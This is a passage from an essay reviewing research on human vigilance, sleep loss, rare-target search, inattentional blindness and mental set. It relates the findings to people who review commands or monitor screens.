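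A bigger problem in applying these results is that the signals were so common. A fifth of the screens in the network-monitoring task were malicious, and the hit rate barely changed. Gyles and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Claypoole and colleagues that also used digits but had signals on 2% of trials or fewer. In that experiment, the hit rate fell by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the rarity of signals may not fully explain the difference. Fitting a psychometric curve requires many signals of different strengths, so the method is hardest to use on tasks where signals are as rare as they are in most real oversight.

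## Experiments on sleep loss and low arousal

The people in the experiments on long watches were mostly rested, but many supervisors start work short of sleep or work at hours when their bodies are ready for sleep. Sleepiness increases lapses, as a long watch does, but it also seems to make people worse at telling signals from non-signals, and in some experiments it made them favour the right side of space over the left.

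### Sleep pressure and the body clock

Alertness depends largely on two processes, sleep pressure and the body clock. Sleep pressure, the drive to sleep, builds with every hour awake and falls during sleep. The body clock raises and lowers alertness over about 24 hours, with a low point in the early morning. During an ordinary day, the clock promotes wakefulness more strongly as sleep pressure builds, so people stay fairly alert until the evening. Late in a night shift, sleep pressure is high and the clock no longer offsets it.

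Sleeping during the day reduces sleep pressure but doesn't immediately shift the body clock. In *The relationship between alertness and spatial attention under simulated shiftwork*, Chandrakumar, Dorrian and colleagues (2020) put 19 people who did not normally work shifts through several simulated night shifts, with seven hours in bed each day. At 5 a.m. they still reacted more slowly than they had at 2 p.m. before the shifts began.

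Sleepy people slow down unevenly. Someone fighting sleep can respond normally several times in a row, drift off for a second or two, and then recover with some effort. Averages such as the median can hide these lapses. If a person takes 250 milliseconds on nine responses out of ten and two seconds on the tenth, the median is still 250 milliseconds, and a colleague watching a few of those responses would probably think nothing was wrong.

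### The psychomotor vigilance task

Sleep researchers measure this unevenness with the psychomotor vigilance task, or PVT. For ten minutes the person waits for a signal that appears at random intervals, typically a counter running up in milliseconds, and presses a button as quickly as possible. Any response slower than 500 milliseconds counts as a lapse.

This definition is looser than one that requires a person to stop processing the task entirely, since someone who responds after 520 milliseconds has noticed the signal. A delay that short wouldn't matter to a developer reading a command. But PVT lapses do seem to indicate a state in which people miss things. When the volunteers on simulated night shifts had more PVT lapses, they also missed more of the dots that flashed in a separate detection task.

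The PVT can't show whether sleepiness affects sensitivity or the criterion, because every item is a signal. It also presents signals every few seconds, far more often than most oversight tasks do.

### Two weeks of short nights

*Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* explains that most laboratory studies of sleep loss keep people awake for at least a whole night, which produces large deficits quickly. Working people more often lose an hour or two a night for weeks. Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003) compared the two kinds of loss by restricting some people's sleep for 14 nights and keeping others awake continuously. They reported that sleeping six hours or less a night produced deficits equal to those from up to two nights without sleep.

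*What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, an online summary from soon.works, points out that this result combines two groups, though people often quote it as if it described six-hour nights. After two weeks, the six-hour group had about as many PVT lapses as people who had missed one night of sleep. Only the four-hour group reached the level of two missed nights.

Across all conditions, the number of lapses depended on how much time people had spent awake beyond 15.84 hours a day. Someone who sleeps six hours a night is awake for 18, an excess of 2.16 hours, which adds up to about 30 hours over two weeks. At four hours a night, the total is about 58 hours, nearly twice as much. These totals are roughly what one would expect if the six-hour group had reached the equivalent of one missed night and the four-hour group two.

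Other experiments confirm that the amount of sleep matters, and that a week may be too short to show how much. In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), 66 volunteers spent three, five, seven or nine hours a night in bed for a week, and lapses rose steadily in the three-hour group. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* compared five hours with six and a half. The two groups deteriorated at almost the same rate in the first week, but in the second, lapses grew about 2.7 times as fast as in the first for the five-hour group, while the rate in the other group hardly changed. A manager who tried such schedules for only a week could easily conclude that they were equally safe.

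In the same experiment, responses slowed unevenly. The standard deviation of reaction times rose about two and a half times as fast as the median in the five-hour group's second week. If every response had slowed by the same amount, the standard deviation would not have risen.

Sleep loss affects some abilities more than others. *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance* cites a meta-analysis of 19 studies that found impairments in thinking, motor skills and mood. In the two-week experiment, according to soon.works, even the four-hour group's performance on serial addition and subtraction fell only to the level seen after one night without sleep, while its lapses of attention reached the level seen after two. Arithmetic tests may therefore underestimate how much two weeks of short sleep impairs someone's ability to monitor a screen.

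### Drowsiness and sensitivity

Xu, Wokke and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of alertness on perceptual detection and discrimination*, reanalysed four experiments in which 113 people performed a task with their eyes closed while drifting between wakefulness and drowsiness. In two of the experiments, people had to detect something faint, either a tone masked by noise or a twitch produced by magnetic stimulation of the brain. In the other two, they had to tell left from right or the word "cone" from "tone". Xu and colleagues judged drowsiness mainly from brain activity in the four seconds before each stimulus, so a difficult stimulus could not make the person look drowsy.

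Drowsiness flattened the psychometric curves and lowered sensitivity (d′) but did not change the criterion. The curves flattened more when people had to tell two things apart than when they had to detect one. This is nearly the opposite of the vigilance decrement in rested people, whose criterion becomes stricter while their sensitivity mostly stays the same.

The loss of sensitivity may be smaller than it appears, because guessing during a lapse also lowers d′, and people on the edge of sleep probably guess often. Lying back in a dim room with closed eyes is also very different from working a console. Still, the four tasks differed enough that the effect is unlikely to be an artifact of one of them.

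### How well people judge their own sleepiness

People can tell when they are short of sleep, but they are much worse at noticing that their performance is still declining. In the 2025 field study *Sleepiness and Fatigue as Consequences of Cumulative Sleep Restriction*, daily sleepiness scores averaged 11 when people slept less and 4.2 when they slept normally, and fatigue ratings rose as well. In Van Dongen and colleagues' experiment, participants' sleepiness ratings suggested that they were largely unaware of their growing impairment.

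One reason is that the feeling of sleepiness tends to level off. In *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes*, young men had their sleep restricted for a week. Their average sleepiness rating on a nine-point scale was 3.22 beforehand, 3.82 after the first short night, 4.66 on the fourth day and 4.73 on the seventh, so it barely rose in the second half of the week. The increase was reliable only in the morning ratings.

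*Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* describes several similar experiments in which subjective sleepiness jumped clearly after the first short night and then rose modestly. In at least one other experiment, six hours in bed had no reliable effect on the first day, but sleepiness then built up strongly. Where sleepiness levels off, asking supervisors whether they feel fit for work may reveal a problem after the first bad night but miss it after the tenth, when they are probably in a worse state.

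### The shift of attention to the right

Damage to the right side of the brain, often from a stroke, can leave people unaware of things on their left. This condition, spatial neglect, gets worse when patients are drowsy, which led researchers to look for a milder version in healthy people. Rested people tend to favour the left slightly. According to the leading theory, the right half of the brain directs attention leftwards and loses its advantage over the left half as alertness falls, so attention moves to the right. If this happened to tired supervisors, they would consistently overlook more on one side of a screen.

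In *Rightward shift in spatial awareness with declining alertness*, Manly, Dobler and colleagues (2005) asked hospital staff to judge which part of a divided line was longer. The staff did this once when rested and once after a double shift, when they had slept about three and a half hours in the previous 24. After the double shift they were more likely to underestimate the left part. Their judgements also drifted rightwards within a session, and a second experiment reproduced this drift.

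In *Losing the left side of the world*, Bareham, Manly and colleagues (2014) had 26 right-handed people lie back in a dark room with their eyes closed and report whether each tone they heard came from the left or the right. For each person, they compared the quarter of tones that followed the drowsiest brain activity with the quarter that followed the most alert. Errors on left-hand tones rose from 13.9% when people were alert to 24.7% when they were drowsy, while errors on right-hand tones went from 14.6% to 12.9%. The responses of 21 of the 26 people shifted to the right.

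Bareham and colleagues report an effect size of d = 1.67, using a formula suited to two separate groups. When the same people are measured twice, as they were here, the more usual effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of those changes. That gives about 0.82, which is still large.

With a left-hand tone as the signal, drowsy people were less able to tell the sides apart (d′ fell from 2.51 to 1.82) and less ready to answer "left" (the criterion rose from 0.03 to 0.49). In their reanalysis, Xu and colleagues found no change in criterion in a similar tone task, but the criterion shifted when they treated right-hand tones as the signal, which they attribute to the same bias.

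These errors could come from a habit of pressing the right-hand button when half asleep, rather than from hearing left-hand tones on the right. Suppose a drowsy person stops processing one tone in eight and presses the right-hand button for those tones. By the lapse formulas, errors would rise from 13.9% to 24.7% on the left and fall from 14.6% to 12.8% on the right, almost exactly the averages that Bareham and colleagues observed. They varied which hand people used, but the right-hand button always meant "right". Such a habit would produce one-sided errors in this task, but not in a job where the response is the same wherever the signal appears.

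Chandrakumar and colleagues' dot task avoids this problem because people gave the same response to dots on either side. As PVT lapses increased, people slowed more for dots on the left, which supports a real shift in attention. But the delays were small, averaging about two milliseconds for each extra PVT lapse, and people did not miss more dots on the left than on the right. A line-judgement task like the one Manly and colleagues used showed no shift. The sample was small and people slept up to seven hours a day, so a shift under severe sleep loss remains possible.

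Participants missed more dots near the edges of the screen than near the centre, and the difference grew as their PVT responses slowed. For a supervisor with a wide display, this narrowing of attention may be a bigger problem than any difference between left and right.

#### Later replications and failures

Jagannathan, Bareham and Bekinschtein (2022), in *Decreasing Alertness Modulates Perceptual Decision-Making*, again found inattention to the left when 32 people became drowsy during a tone task. Two of these three researchers had worked on the 2014 experiment, so this is not an independent replication. The direction of the shift also seems to depend on handedness. A similar tone task produced the opposite shift in 26 people who were not right-handed. Chandrakumar, Coussens and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonous driving induces shifts in spatial attention as a function of handedness*, found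 that shifts in attention during an hour of simulated driving also depended on handedness.

Across 19 articles published by 2019, the average effect of alertness on spatial bias was small (d = 0.30). *Reducing alertness does not affect line bisection bias in neurotypical participants* (Smaczny, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment that did not detect this effect. The researchers preregistered their analysis and had 97 people mark the middle of lines before and after a dull 50-minute task. Reactions slowed during the task and a measure of general attention fell (d = 0.34), but the two measures of spatial bias barely changed (d = 0.09 and −0.01). An experiment with 97 people would detect an effect of d = 0.30 about five times in six.

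Smaczny and colleagues suspect that the shift appears only when people have to react quickly, because people marking a line have time to look at both ends. If they are right, the shift matters more for a driver than for a developer with a command waiting on the screen. Their explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and their participants were bored rather than seriously short of sleep.

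Total sleep loss doesn't reliably produce the shift either. For *Noradrenergic activity as a key target in modulating consciousness*, Karampela, Fontan and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of 31 people who reported the positions of discs on a screen. After a night without sleep, the bias in their brain responses moved further left, the opposite of the prediction. A sedative moved it right in another group. The researchers propose that the sleep-deprived people were working to stay awake. Their heart rates rose during the task, but the sedated people's did not. Accuracy on clearly visible discs was the same with and without sleep, so the changes in brain response had no apparent effect on errors.

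There is reasonable evidence that right-handed people close to falling asleep make more errors about things on their left, at least in tone tasks. The evidence that tired people at work miss more signals on the left is still too weak to guide control room design.

### Experienced staff on ordinary shifts

These experiments mostly tested healthy young volunteers. The hospital workers were an exception, but they judged lines rather than anything from their own jobs. Chandrakumar and colleagues suggest that the effects could be worse in real shift workers, who are often chronically short of sleep. However, staff can stand up, talk to a colleague or drink coffee, and they have reasons to fight sleep that a volunteer lying in a dark room does not. The effort that Karampela and colleagues propose might therefore protect them for a while, though nobody knows for how long, or how much worse they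 would perform later in the shift as a result.

Experienced staff may also differ from volunteers in how well they tolerate sleep loss. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, found stable, trait-like differences in how badly sleep loss affects people. Those who cope poorly with nights may move to day jobs, so experiments on volunteers could overstate how vulnerable night staff are. The opposite is also possible, since people often work nights because they need the money, however badly they cope.

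It is also unclear whether years of practice help. An experienced radiologist might recognise a tumour in a brief alert moment between lapses, or might know the routine for normal scans so well that they continue it through a lapse and miss the tumour. To find out, researchers would need to measure the alertness of working staff just before signals that could be verified, but most of these jobs have too few signals for that.

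## Experiments on rare and unexpected targets

Most of the experiments on long watches and sleep loss used frequent signals. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied the frequency of signals, which researchers on visual search call targets. People searching pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only one in a hundred did, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches for letters, road hazards, weapons in X-rayed bags and cancers in mammograms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the effect as particularly stubborn.

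Misses keep rising as prevalence falls below 1%. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2013), Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time. The rate was 27% for the 30 kinds of item that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare items were different objects from the common ones, and players had less practice with them, so expectation may not explain the whole gap. But people at work lack practice with rare signals too. About 0.5% of screening mammograms contain a cancer, and fewer than 0.05% contain architectural distortion, one sign of it.

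### Two thresholds

Godwin, Hout and colleagues (2021) explain in *Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments* that a person searching a picture moves their eyes four or five times a second, mostly to objects that resemble the target, and doesn't look at everything. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) treat such a search as a series of decisions. The searcher judges how much each object looks like the target. If the evidence exceeds a first threshold, the searcher answers "present" and ends the search. Otherwise, the searcher moves on to another object, unless the search has lasted long enough to reach a second threshold, the quitting threshold, in which case the searcher answers "absent".

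The first threshold is the criterion from signal detection theory, applied to one object at a time. When targets are rare, this criterion rises, so people reject targets they have looked at. The quitting threshold also falls, so they stop searching before they reach some targets.

The chance of finding a target is therefore the chance of looking at it multiplied by the chance of recognising it when looking. In an eye-tracking study by Peltier and Becker, where 10% of displays contained a target, people had never looked at the target in 76% of their misses. Suppose that someone misses 30 targets in 100 and that the same split applies. They never looked at about 23 of the 30, and they looked at the other seven but rejected them. They recognised 70 of the 77 targets they looked at, or 91%. Getting this person to look at everything would cut misses from 30% to about 9%, whereas getting them to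 recognise every target they already look at would cut misses only to 23%.

Wolfe and Van Wert wanted to rule out a simpler explanation, that people get faster at whichever answer they give most often and make mistakes because they rush. They put targets in 98% of simulated bags. False alarms went up, as expected if the criterion had loosened, but the frequent "present" answers did not get faster, and the rare "absent" answers became much slower. In a second experiment, prevalence rose and fell in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. People's criterion and the time they took to answer "absent" changed with prevalence, while their sensitivity (d′) and the time they took to report a target did not.

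Some misses are slips of the finger. Fleck and Mitroff argued in 2007 that people who have answered "absent" dozens of times in a row sometimes press that key before they can stop themselves, and that they catch these errors if they can correct their last answer. Slips don't explain every miss, because Van Wert and colleagues found in 2009 that people still often missed some types of rare target even when they could correct themselves.

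A more serious problem for the quitting-threshold explanation is that a radar operator never answers "absent" and moves on to the next picture, so there is no search to quit. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) compared people searching still displays with people who watched 24 shapes drift across a screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key only when they saw a target. The low-prevalence effect was about as large for the moving shapes as for the still ones. In a second experiment, people looked for two targets at once, one of which appeared four times as often as the other. They missed a larger share of the rarer target, although stopping early should have affected both equally.

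Becker and colleagues favour an activation threshold, which is roughly how promising an object has to look before a person inspects it. This would also explain why people never look directly at most of the rare targets they miss. It doesn't explain why "absent" answers get faster when people can end the search themselves, so early quitting probably still adds to the misses in those tasks.

#### When a strict criterion is reasonable

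A stricter criterion isn't irrational if all errors are equally bad. With the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, an observer makes the fewest errors in total when

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where p is the prevalence. When p is one half, the best c is zero. For reviewer A, who has a d′ of 2.93 and sees dangerous commands 2% of the time, the best c is 3.89/2.93, or about 1.33. At that criterion, A would miss about nine of the 20 dangerous commands and refuse only two or three of the 980 harmless ones. That is 11 or 12 errors, compared with 51 at A's original criterion of 0.18.

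The calculation gives a bad result because it gives a lost database and a needless interruption equal weight. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the fraction becomes (1 − p)/(kp), and at 2% prevalence a neutral criterion is best only when k is 49. So people whose criterion drifts upwards may be maximising accuracy well, but accuracy is the wrong thing to maximise in most oversight tasks.

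### How much the criterion shifts

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 1% to 30% of displays (usually 2% to 5%) contained targets with one in which about half did. Effects were measured with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. People's criterion was more conservative when targets were rare (g = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46, where negative values mean more conservative). Their sensitivity did not change reliably (g = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37).

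The figure of 1.80 is probably too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which often happens when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think that differences in design are a more likely cause. They also argue that unpublished results would be unlikely to overturn such a large effect, partly because their prediction interval, the range where they would expect a new study's result to fall, runs from −3.50 to −0.10, which is entirely negative. But they calculated that interval from the same published studies, so any publication bias would affect it too. They also left out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons for lack of data. These problems cast little doubt on the direction of the effect, which is very large even if the true figure is half as big.

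The shift was larger when the two conditions differed more in prevalence, with each additional percentage point adding about 0.05 to the size of g. This suggests that people adjust to how rare targets are rather than simply switching into a "rare target" mode.

#### The effect of feedback

The criterion shifted more when people were told after every trial whether they had been right. The difference in g was 0.97, with a wide interval (0.08 to 1.86). Caruso and colleagues ran 24 tests of this kind and only two were significant, when about one would be by chance, so the meta-analysis alone is weak evidence that feedback increases the shift. However, feedback was their main hypothesis, and individual experiments support it. Lyu and colleagues asked novices and experts to identify cancerous blood cells. Making those cells rare shifted the criterion in both groups with feedback, but not reliably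 in either group without it.

When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which probably teaches people to expect nothing. Without feedback, the effect can reverse. Levari and colleagues showed people coloured dots one at a time and reduced the share of one colour. As that colour became rarer, people counted more of the ambiguous dots as examples of it.

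Caruso and colleagues infer that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the problem for jobs in which people rarely learn whether they were right. That seems plausible, but Becker and colleagues gave no feedback and still found the effect. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) also reports that expert mammographers missed a much higher percentage of cancers in their normal clinical work than when they read the same cases in a session where half had cancer.

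#### Professionals and their expectations

Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. There is little sign that training protects people from the effect, though this doesn't prove that both groups are equally affected. If the criterion depends on how often someone has encountered a signal, long experience of a job in which signals are rare could entrench the effect, and colleagues with the same experience would probably shift their criteria in the same direction.

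Telling people how common hazards will be may not help much. In *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, Tai, Grange and Honey (2026) had 48 students act as firefighters in a virtual burning building and remove explosive cylinders from among harmless ones of similar size. The students trained with an average of either two or six explosive cylinders per building. Before the test, the researchers told them accurately whether the number would rise, fall or stay about the same. Despite this warning, students who had trained with many hazards and then met few removed more harmless cylinders than those whose rate hadn't changed.

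This shows that a loose criterion can outlast accurate instructions. Misses stayed low in every group, so the experiment gives no evidence that a strict criterion persists after signals have become common, which would be more dangerous. However, every building contained at least one explosive cylinder, so the students never went through repeated searches without finding anything.

### Mind wandering as a rival explanation

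Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, propose that rare targets make a search boring, which leads people to think about other things and miss targets. They analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a coloured T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. A quarter of the displays were followed by a question about whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. Participants received no feedback, because people who knew they had made an error might have blamed it on mind wandering.

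People in the 10% group missed more targets, and people in both groups missed more when they said their minds had wandered. Dewis and colleagues then compared statistical models with and without each factor. For displays that contained a target, the best model included mind wandering but not prevalence. They conclude that mind wandering accounts for most of the low-prevalence effect, although they say that prevalence probably also has some direct effect.

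The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because it measures how well each factor predicts a miss on a particular trial. Mind wandering varied from trial to trial, while each participant had the same prevalence throughout. The models also included a separate baseline accuracy for each participant, which can absorb much of the effect of prevalence. Leaving prevalence out would therefore worsen a model's predictions only slightly, even if prevalence caused most of the misses. The winning model also includes no effect of prevalence on mind wandering, so it isn't a mediation model, in which prevalence would affect accuracy by changing mind wandering.

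The regression estimates from the same data roughly indicate how much of the effect occurs through mind wandering. Suppose people in the 50% group let their minds wander on 30% of displays and find 90% of targets when focused. If the published coefficients are differences between the groups, the other figures can be calculated from these two.

| | Targets in 50% of displays | Targets in 10% of displays |
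|---|---|---|
| Targets found when focused | 90% | 83% |
| Targets found when mind wandering | 84% | 71% |
| Displays on which the mind wandered | 30% | 40% |
| Targets found overall | 88.1% | 78.4% |

The gap between the groups is almost ten percentage points. If the second group's minds had wandered on only 30% of displays, the group would have found 79.7% of targets, so the additional mind wandering accounts for little more than one point. Even when everyone is focused, a gap of about seven points remains. Other assumptions would change these numbers, but it is hard to find reasonable ones under which more frequent mind wandering explains most of the gap.

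People also raised fewer false alarms and answered "absent" faster when targets were rare, whereas they raised more false alarms and answered "absent" slightly more slowly when their minds wandered. A stricter criterion and a lower quitting threshold predict both effects of low prevalence, while more mind wandering predicts the opposite effects.

Lapses can look like a criterion shift, but they also reduce measured sensitivity, as they did for reviewer A. If lapses were the main cause of the low-prevalence effect, the meta-analysis should have found a clear loss of sensitivity along with the large criterion shift.

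The self-reports also have limitations. Dewis and colleagues randomly assigned people to a level of prevalence but could not randomly assign mind wandering, so boredom or low motivation might cause both the wandering and the misses. People also had to judge their thoughts after the display had gone. The 10% group reported more mind wandering than the 50% group after displays that contained a target, but not reliably more after displays that didn't. Targets appeared at random, so they can't have affected what people were thinking before a display came up. Either the difference is partly noise or something about seeing and answering a target display changed what people reported.

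Dewis and colleagues point out that asking the question so often may also have kept people more focused than usual, so their minds might wander more in an uninterrupted search. Mind wandering is clearly associated with misses, and it seems to do more harm when targets are rare, but the threshold account explains the pattern of errors much better.

### Searching by hand

Many real searches involve moving things, such as opening a bag or scrolling through a file. In *No stone unturned*, Dewis, Metcalf and colleagues (2026) asked people to rotate virtual cubes and look for a T on one of the faces. The first experiment used four cubes and the second used eight, and the target was again present in either 10% or 50% of trials.

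People missed more of the rare targets, but they searched just as long, turned the cubes just as fast and revealed as many of the hidden faces. In the first experiment, the data on revealed faces were about ten times as likely if prevalence had no effect as if it had one, and in the second they were about 14 times as likely. So the low-prevalence effect doesn't require people to give up early, which agrees with the results for moving shapes.

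The researchers counted a face as revealed once it had been on the screen for a quarter of a second. They didn't track eye movements, and some people may have turned every cube without paying much attention to what was on it. A supervisor who checked only whether a screener had opened every compartment could be misled in the same way. The experiment was also short, at 120 trials per person. Those in the 10% group had only about 12 targets, and they may not have had time to learn that a thorough search was usually wasted.

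### Signals nobody was told to expect

In all these experiments, people knew what the target looked like. A supervisor may also need to notice something nobody anticipated, and people often miss such things when they are busy with another task. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, Simons and Chabris asked people to count the passes between basketball players in a video, and many did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

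In a similar experiment in 2013, Drew and colleagues asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous, in five CT scans of 100 to 500 images each. In the last scan, a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

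Neither of the two thresholds explains this well. The radiologists hadn't stopped searching early, and the scans contained about ten nodules each, so they expected to find something. A likelier reason is that the gorilla was large and dark, and they had tuned their attention to small, bright spots, which probably helped them find nodules.

An experimenter can use this kind of surprise only once per person, because participants then start looking for unusual targets. With 24 observations, the true miss rate could be between about 64% and 93%. A fairer objection is that a gorilla has no medical meaning, so a radiologist who filters it out has not harmed the patient.

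Other studies have answered this objection by using findings that matter. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, identified five papers on radiology, some of which used unexpected abnormalities such as a large breast mass. In an experiment published by Williams and colleagues in 2021, about two-thirds of radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a breast mass some nine centimetres across. Almost all of a second group, asked to look for a wider range of abnormalities, reported it. The mass was equally visible to both groups, so the instructions seem to explain most of the difference.

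Whether expertise helps is less clear. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023) cites evidence that skilled basketball players notice the gorilla in the video more often than novices do. It also notes that four of the radiologists in Drew and colleagues' experiment saw the gorilla in the lung scan, while none of the novices did, though four is a small number. In its own experiment, however, fingerprint analysts and novices compared prints, one of which had a gorilla hidden in it, and the analysts were more likely than the novices to miss the gorilla when it was large.

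These results may be compatible. Experts may have more attention to spare for surprises if the main task demands less of it, but if their skill consists largely of ignoring what doesn't matter, they will also be better at ignoring surprises. In both cases, noticing the unexpected thing depends on whether it resembles anything they have learned to look for, so years of practice on ordinary cases might do little to help them notice a kind of failure that has never happened before.

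Radiologists have a partial defence against missing unexpected abnormalities. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* explains that they are trained to look for "incidental findings", which are abnormalities that may matter but are not the reason for the scan, such as a lung nodule on a scan ordered to check for pneumonia. Some radiologists follow set routines that check for such abnormalities even when they don't expect them in a particular patient, but these routines work only for problems that someone has thought to include.

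### Missing a second target

Finding one abnormality can make a radiologist less likely to notice another in the same image. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search", a name that suggests the reader is content with the first finding and stops looking. In terms of the two thresholds, the first finding would lower the quitting threshold, so the reader would stop before looking at the second abnormality.

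The first finding might instead change what the reader is looking for. Someone who has found a nodule may keep looking for nodules and miss a broken rib. Eye tracking could help distinguish this from early stopping, because a reader looking for the wrong thing would sometimes look directly at the abnormality they failed to report. Telling readers to keep searching would help those who stop early but do little for those who are still searching carefully for the wrong thing.

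After finding one dangerous line in a long script, a developer might send the script back without reading the rest, or look only for other lines like the first. Low prevalence could add to the problem, since someone who expects about one dangerous line in a thousand may not expect two in the same script. That reasoning is sound only if faults are independent, and they often aren't. A misunderstanding about which server is the test server, for example, could easily produce more than one bad line.

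## Experiments on how one line of reasoning blocks others

A radiologist who finds one nodule and then looks only for more nodules is misdirecting their attention. Mental sets like this are hard to study in a hospital because researchers can't be sure what the radiologist would otherwise have noticed. Psychologists have mostly used puzzles and chess positions instead, because they can check that people find the better answer when nothing distracts them from it.

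### Luchins's water jars

In 1942 the American psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jars of known capacity. With jars holding 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, the solution is to fill the second jar, then pour from it into the first jar once and into the third jar twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. The five introductory problems all had solutions of this form, and people quickly got used to the method.

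Luchins then gave them jars holding 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The habitual method works, because 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20. But 23 − 3 is also 20. More than 80% of people missed the short method on problems like this, according to Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?*

Habitually using a slow method does little harm if it gives the right answer, but the habit causes errors when a problem needs a different method. *Mind the Trap* (Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran, 2012) includes a problem with jars holding 14, 39 and 8 units and a target of 6. The habitual method gives 39 − 14 − 8 − 8 = 9, but the target can be reached with 14 − 8 = 6. On a problem of this kind, 64% of the people who had practised the long method failed, compared with 5% of those who had skipped the introductory problems. Many of the people who had practised the long method said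 there was no solution.

Practice also seems to narrow where people look. Ninomiya, Terai and Miwa (2022), in *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure*, showed students five jars in a row while tracking their eyes. The practised solution used the middle jar and the two to its right. After eight problems, a shorter solution also worked, using the middle jar and one on the left. Of the 46 students in the analysis, 15 never found it in 50 problems. At the start of practice, these 15 spent 16% of the time looking at the left side, about as much as the students who later succeeded. By the time the others typically found the shorter solution, the 15 were looking left only about 3% of the time. The successful students were still looking left 12% of the time on the problem just before they found it.

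The students had to respond as soon as they had a solution, so ignoring the jars on the left was a sensible way to go faster. Some of the successful students may also have looked left because they already suspected a shortcut. Still, attention narrowed during the task, in people who had started out like everyone else. A developer who has approved two hundred commands might read only the first word of each for the same reason.

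### Chess players and a familiar checkmate

Solving five water-jar puzzles doesn't make anyone an expert, so those experiments can't show whether experts have the same problem. Chess is better for testing this because ratings measure players' skill fairly precisely. The average rating is 1500 and the standard deviation is 200.

Bilalić and colleagues showed 34 strong chess players a position in which White could force checkmate in five moves by "smothered mate", a well-known sequence in which White sacrifices the queen to block the enemy king's escape. White could also force checkmate in three moves with a less familiar sequence. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win and thought aloud. Those who missed the three-move mate then saw the same position with one black bishop on a different square, which ruled out smothered mate but not the shorter solution. A separate group of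 24 weaker players saw only this second version.

| Level | Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the short mate with smothered mate available | Found it with smothered mate ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Master | 6 | 5.5 | 100% | Not tested |
| International Master | 6 | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 11 | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 11 | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 8 | 2 | Not tested | 63% |
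| Class B | 8 | 1 | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 8 | 0 | Not tested | 0% |

If ratings follow a bell curve, only about one rated player in 700 is as strong as a Candidate Master. Yet none of the Candidate Masters tested found the short mate while the familiar smothered mate was available. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the familiar solution made strong players perform like players about three standard deviations weaker. Masters, for example, did about as well when it was available as Class B players did when it wasn't.

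That comparison probably overstates how much the familiar solution blocked the shorter one. Every player saw smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter, but typically for only seven to ten seconds. Once smothered mate was ruled out, Candidate Masters took an average of two minutes to find the short mate. Players who already had a good answer could stop searching, so some may have missed the short mate because they stopped early. But players who found it had not searched noticeably longer than those who missed it, so persistence doesn't explain why the strongest players did better.

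In a second experiment, players looked for the best move in more ordinary positions. In the four harder positions, International Masters and Grand Masters found it 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. In a fifth, easier position, all of these players found it. A familiar solution seems to interfere most when the better one is moderately hard to see.

In a third experiment, the set was a reason for rejecting a plan. Twelve players who specialised in a particular line of play saw a position where a standard plan worked, then one where a bishop on a different square made the plan a mistake. In the last position, the bishop was still on that square, but a knight had also moved and the plan worked again. Four of the five Grand Masters found it, and none of the other seven players did. Most players had mentioned the plan and dismissed it. Supervisors could make the same mistake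 if they learn that a certain reading rules out a fault and keep relying on that rule after something else has changed.

#### What the players said and where they looked

Researchers can use eye tracking to check what players say about their own search. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave the smothered-mate position to one new group of Candidate Masters and the altered version to another. They measured how long the players looked at squares that mattered only for the smothered mate and at squares that mattered only for the shorter mate.

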